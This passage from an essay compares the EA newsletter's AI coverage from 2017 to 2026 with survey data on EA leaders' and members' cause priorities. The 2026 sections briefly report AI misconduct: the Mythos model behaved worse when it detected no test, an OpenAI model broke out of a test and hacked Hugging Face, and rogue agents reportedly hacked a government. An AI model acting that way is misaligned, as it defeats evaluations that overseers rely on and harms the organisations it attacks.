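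These numbers are not comparable enough to show a trend. An issue had three or four chances to count as an AI issue in 2017, but only one line in 2023, which CEA wrote to get people to open the email. Counting articles also gives a different result from counting highlights. Six of the seven issues from early 2019 had an article on AI, but that can't be compared directly with the two in twelve from the year before, because the December 2018 issue also had an AI article and none of its highlights mentioned it.

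The apparent drop from 2017 to 2018 is probably because 12 of the 15 highlights from April to August 2018 were about conferences, job openings or CEA's own plans, which left little room for highlights about any particular cause.

Even the record of subject lines is slightly uncertain. The archive's version for May 2023 mentions pigs, malaria vaccines and jobs, while the version Vaintrob later published ends with "regulating AI", which would bring that year's count to seven. CEA may have tested two subject lines on different readers, as many senders of mass emails do.

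### The newsletter in 2023

*2023* (Lizka Vaintrob, 2024), a review of the year with excerpts from every issue, allows a better comparison. It includes 34 featured items, each with a paragraph or more of explanation, which are fairly similar to the articles of 2019. Eight of the items (24%) were about AI, though one of those was partly about virus research. Ten were about global health and development, and six were about animals.

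AI's share had grown since 2019, but a difference of one or two items would close most of the gap. AI and other dangers to humanity's future together made up 32% of the articles in 2019 and 32% of the featured items in 2023. AI took up more of that 32% in 2023, which left less for subjects such as nuclear war and asteroids.

AI coverage changed more in the short links below the features. In January 2023 none of the six links was about AI. By November a separate AI list had seven of the fourteen entries, including ones on the UK's AI Safety Summit, President Biden's executive order on AI and the firing of Sam Altman as head of OpenAI. In December the AI list was down to four of thirteen.

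The 2023 summaries also contained much more information than those of 2019, enough for a subscriber to disagree with a point without clicking on a link. In April, Vaintrob described concerns that a proposed six-month pause in AI development might be too short or might make competition between developers worse. In May she listed several of Luke Muehlhauser's proposals for US policy, such as licensing large clusters of advanced chips and having independent auditors test powerful models. In June she reported on a survey that asked experts what AI companies should do, and noted that 51 of 93 had replied.

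She also took sides more openly. A September item described publishing AI models for anyone to download as "a risky and irreversible choice" and recommended controlled access for researchers.

Vaintrob sorted the year's best content into five sections, and the one on AI was the longest. She wrote that it left out great technical research in favour of strategy and governance. The 2019 articles had also favoured strategy and governance over technical research.

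### The newsletter in 2026

The April 2026 issue is signed "Toby", presumably Toby Tremlett. Its three main articles cover AI, whether stunning fish before slaughter works, and the charity GiveDirectly. The AI article comes first and reports that the AI company Anthropic had decided not to release its new model, Mythos, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

Tremlett wrote that this was the first such decision by a leading company in seven years. The earlier decision was surely OpenAI's choice to hold back the full GPT-2. The newsletter covered that in March 2019, so the two items make an unusually fair comparison.

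The GPT-2 item is a few sentences long, while the Mythos item runs to about 240 words and is much more specific. Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in a widely used operating system, and Anthropic was giving a group of companies early access so they could fix such flaws. The model detected that it was being tested 78% of the time, and it behaved worse when it detected no test.

The danger is also more immediate than it was in 2019, when OpenAI's worries included fake news and spam. Tremlett warned that anyone with access to Mythos might be able to steal data or interrupt electricity grids.

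Yet the later item is more sceptical. Tremlett advised readers to take the news "with a pinch of salt", because it made Anthropic look responsible and powerful, and because companies' own tests tend to favour their models. The GPT-2 item left out similar complaints about OpenAI.

The editor changed again that summer. In August, Ozy Brennan, who writes the blog Thing of Things, announced in *Linkpost for August* (Brennan, 2026) that they would be writing the newsletter "for the next while". They promised to cover all the important news for people in EA, including the boring parts, and to leave out less important news even if it was interesting. This rule is clearer than anything Gertler seems to have published.

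The sign-up page, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *The Effective Altruism Newsletter*, shows three subject lines from this period:

- **August:** "Rogue AI, cage-free misses, AI money"
- **September:** "Detecting viruses in sewers, what works for animals, scaling family planning, and more"
- **October:** "Rogue AI agents hack a government and AI lab reporting is still too slow"

The rogue AI in August's subject line was probably the OpenAI model that broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, since Brennan covered that story on the blog the same month. October's subject line is more striking because it mentions only AI, while every subject line from 2023 and 2024 that mentioned AI also mentioned something else.

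### What EA's leaders and members wanted

On 12 November 2019, Gertler published the results of a survey of people invited to the EA Leaders Forum, a private annual event that CEA organised. CEA and 80,000 Hours had sent the survey to 56 people around the start of July, just as the run of seven newsletters was ending, and 33 replied. They said what percentage of the movement's money and people should go to each cause over the next five years.

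On average they gave 54% to the long-term future, which included AI, pandemics and other threats to humanity's survival. About 24% went to global health and animal welfare, and another 20% to "meta" work, such as building the movement and comparing causes. A reader who commented on the results put the share for AI alone at about 30%. AI's share of the newsletter was little more than half that.

But this was a narrow group. Six of the 33 worked at Open Philanthropy and four at the Future of Humanity Institute, and none of the thirteen organisations named in the results worked mainly on global poverty. Gertler warned in the post that the results didn't represent EA as a whole, and he told a critic in the comments that he wouldn't give much weight to the figures on causes.

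The EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities runs and anyone in the movement can take, had different results. In the *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 1,687 people named a top cause. Global poverty came first, climate change second and AI risk third. But poverty's lead depended partly on the question. When people could rate several causes as the top priority, 476 of 2,164 gave poverty that rating, and 356 of those also gave it to at least one other cause.

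Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours tried to reconcile the two surveys in *New data suggests the leaders priorities represent the core*. The 2019 EA Survey had asked people to rate their involvement in EA from 1 to 5. Among the roughly 450 who answered 5, 48% chose a long-term cause as their top priority, 28% a meta cause and 24% a near-term one. These shares were close to the leaders' ideal budget. Among those who answered 3, the most popular causes were global poverty (30%) and climate change (20%). Todd concluded that the leaders' priorities did represent those of the movement's core, which he put at 1,000 to 2,000 people, and that the main divide was between the core and everyone else.

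A commenter called Denise objected that people unconvinced by the long-term causes might have drifted away, or stopped thinking of themselves as involved. The core would then agree with its leaders because those who disagreed had left. Todd accepted that this might be a factor. Another commenter, who knew more people who had changed their minds than people who had left, thought Todd's main point still stood. The *EA Survey 2019 Series* gives this some support. Among respondents who had switched causes, 57% had left global poverty and 54% had moved to long-term causes. However, people who had quit EA were unlikely to fill in the survey, so it can't settle the matter.

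The 2019 link with involvement appeared again in *EAS2020 Cause Prioritization*, where Moss and Schmiess found that more involved people were more likely to support long-term and meta causes. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* reported that global poverty, AI risk and biosecurity ranked highest in a later round with about 3,000 respondents.

By the 2024 EA Survey, AI risk had caught up with global health and poverty as a priority. Of about 1,850 respondents, 35% called AI risk a top priority, and 30% said the same of global health and poverty. When asked to divide EA's resources, they gave on average 37% to near-term work for people, 24% to near-term work for animals and 35% to long-term causes.

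The table sets these figures beside the newsletter's. It counts climate change as a near-term cause, as Todd did.

| | Near-term causes | Long-term causes, including AI | Meta, general and other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter articles, January–July 2019 | 54% | 32% | 15% |
| Newsletter featured items, 2023 | 53% | 32% | 15% |
| Leaders' ideal budget, 2019 | 24% | 54% | 22% |
| Top cause of the most involved, 2019 | 24% | 48% | 28% |
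| Members' ideal budget, 2024 | 61% | 35% | 10% |

The rows don't measure quite the same thing, and the last row adds up to more than 100% because each answer was averaged separately. Still, the newsletter was much closer to the wider membership than to the leaders. That makes sense, because even if every member of Todd's core had subscribed, they would have made up at most 4% of the list in 2019.

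Funding, another measure of priorities, was also weighted towards the near term. Todd noted that global health received more than any other issue. In 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), he made what he called extremely rough estimates for 2019 and concluded that the most pressing gap was in "broad longtermism", meaning work on the long-term future that isn't tied to a particular threat. So even Todd, who wanted EA to do more for the long-term future, didn't necessarily think AI was the most neglected part of it.

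### Complaints about too much AI, and too little

Some of the leaders thought EA was focusing too much on AI. One worried that the movement was betting too heavily on it and that AI would fall far short of expectations. That fear looks badly wrong in 2026. Another said the focus on AI frustrated people who had trouble finding a way to contribute to it, which is a better complaint because it holds however powerful AI becomes.

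Some Forum users criticised CEA more directly. One argued that the survey had mostly reached organisations in London and the San Francisco Bay Area that cared about the long-term future, and that readers would mistake the result for the view of EA leaders in general.

Dalton, by then CEA's executive director, conceded that CEA had a history of promoting longtermism, the view that the long-term future should be a central concern, in somewhat underhand ways. He gave the 2018 EA Handbook as an example, agreeing with the complaints about its balance and adding that he had consulted too few researchers with other views. He wanted CEA to become more neutral, and suggested paying an outside contractor to find and survey people who had spent at least two years comparing causes full-time. This would have been a slow and expensive way to decide how much to say about each cause, and there is no sign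 that the newsletter's editors used it.

Nobody in that exchange complained about the newsletter and, judging by the 2019 figures, they had little reason to. If anything, it was open to the opposite criticism. Todd argued against attracting newcomers by talking a lot more about climate change and global health. He doubted this was a better way to find people who would end up in the core, and thought some would feel tricked when they discovered what the core really cared about. A subscriber who joined EA because of the 2019 articles might well have been surprised that its leaders wanted more than half of all resources to go to the long-term future.

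### Why AI got the space it did

If the editors were simply following the community, the newsletter's coverage should match the community's survey responses and change with them. The coverage does roughly match the priorities of the membership as a whole. It also shifted from other catastrophes towards AI, and respondents' ratings of AI kept rising after 2020 while their ratings of nuclear and other risks to humanity's survival fell. Climate change is an exception, as it was the second most popular cause in 2019 but had too few articles that year to need its own category.

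News events explain the changes within 2023 better than shifts in EA opinion do. Vaintrob edited the newsletter all year, and opinion can't have shifted enough in ten months to take AI from none of the short links to half of them. The increase came as governments and AI companies were making news, and it partly reversed in December. The 2026 issues also support this explanation, since their lead stories were about things AI systems had just done. In 2019, apart from GPT-2 and the launch of CSET, the editor mostly had interviews and career advice to link to.

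News alone would have put more AI into the featured items. No issue in 2023 featured more than one AI item, and November's featured none, even though half its short links were about AI. An editor balancing causes for newcomers might produce this pattern, but it could also be luck, since eight AI items placed at random in that year's 34 featured slots would land in eight different issues about one time in nine. The April 2026 issue, with one article each on AI, animals and poverty, makes luck less likely. However, no editor seems to have described such a policy, and one issue in March 2019 had two AI articles.

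Format changes matter most for comparisons across years. They probably account for the dip in 2018, and moving the organisational updates to the Forum certainly took some AI news out of the email. The effect of a new editor is harder to isolate. Brennan took over within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, so the AI-heavy subject lines of August and October could reflect Brennan's taste or the news. Brennan's blog post that month had seven items on AI, more than on global poverty and animals combined, which suggests some personal interest. But September's subject line doesn't mention AI.
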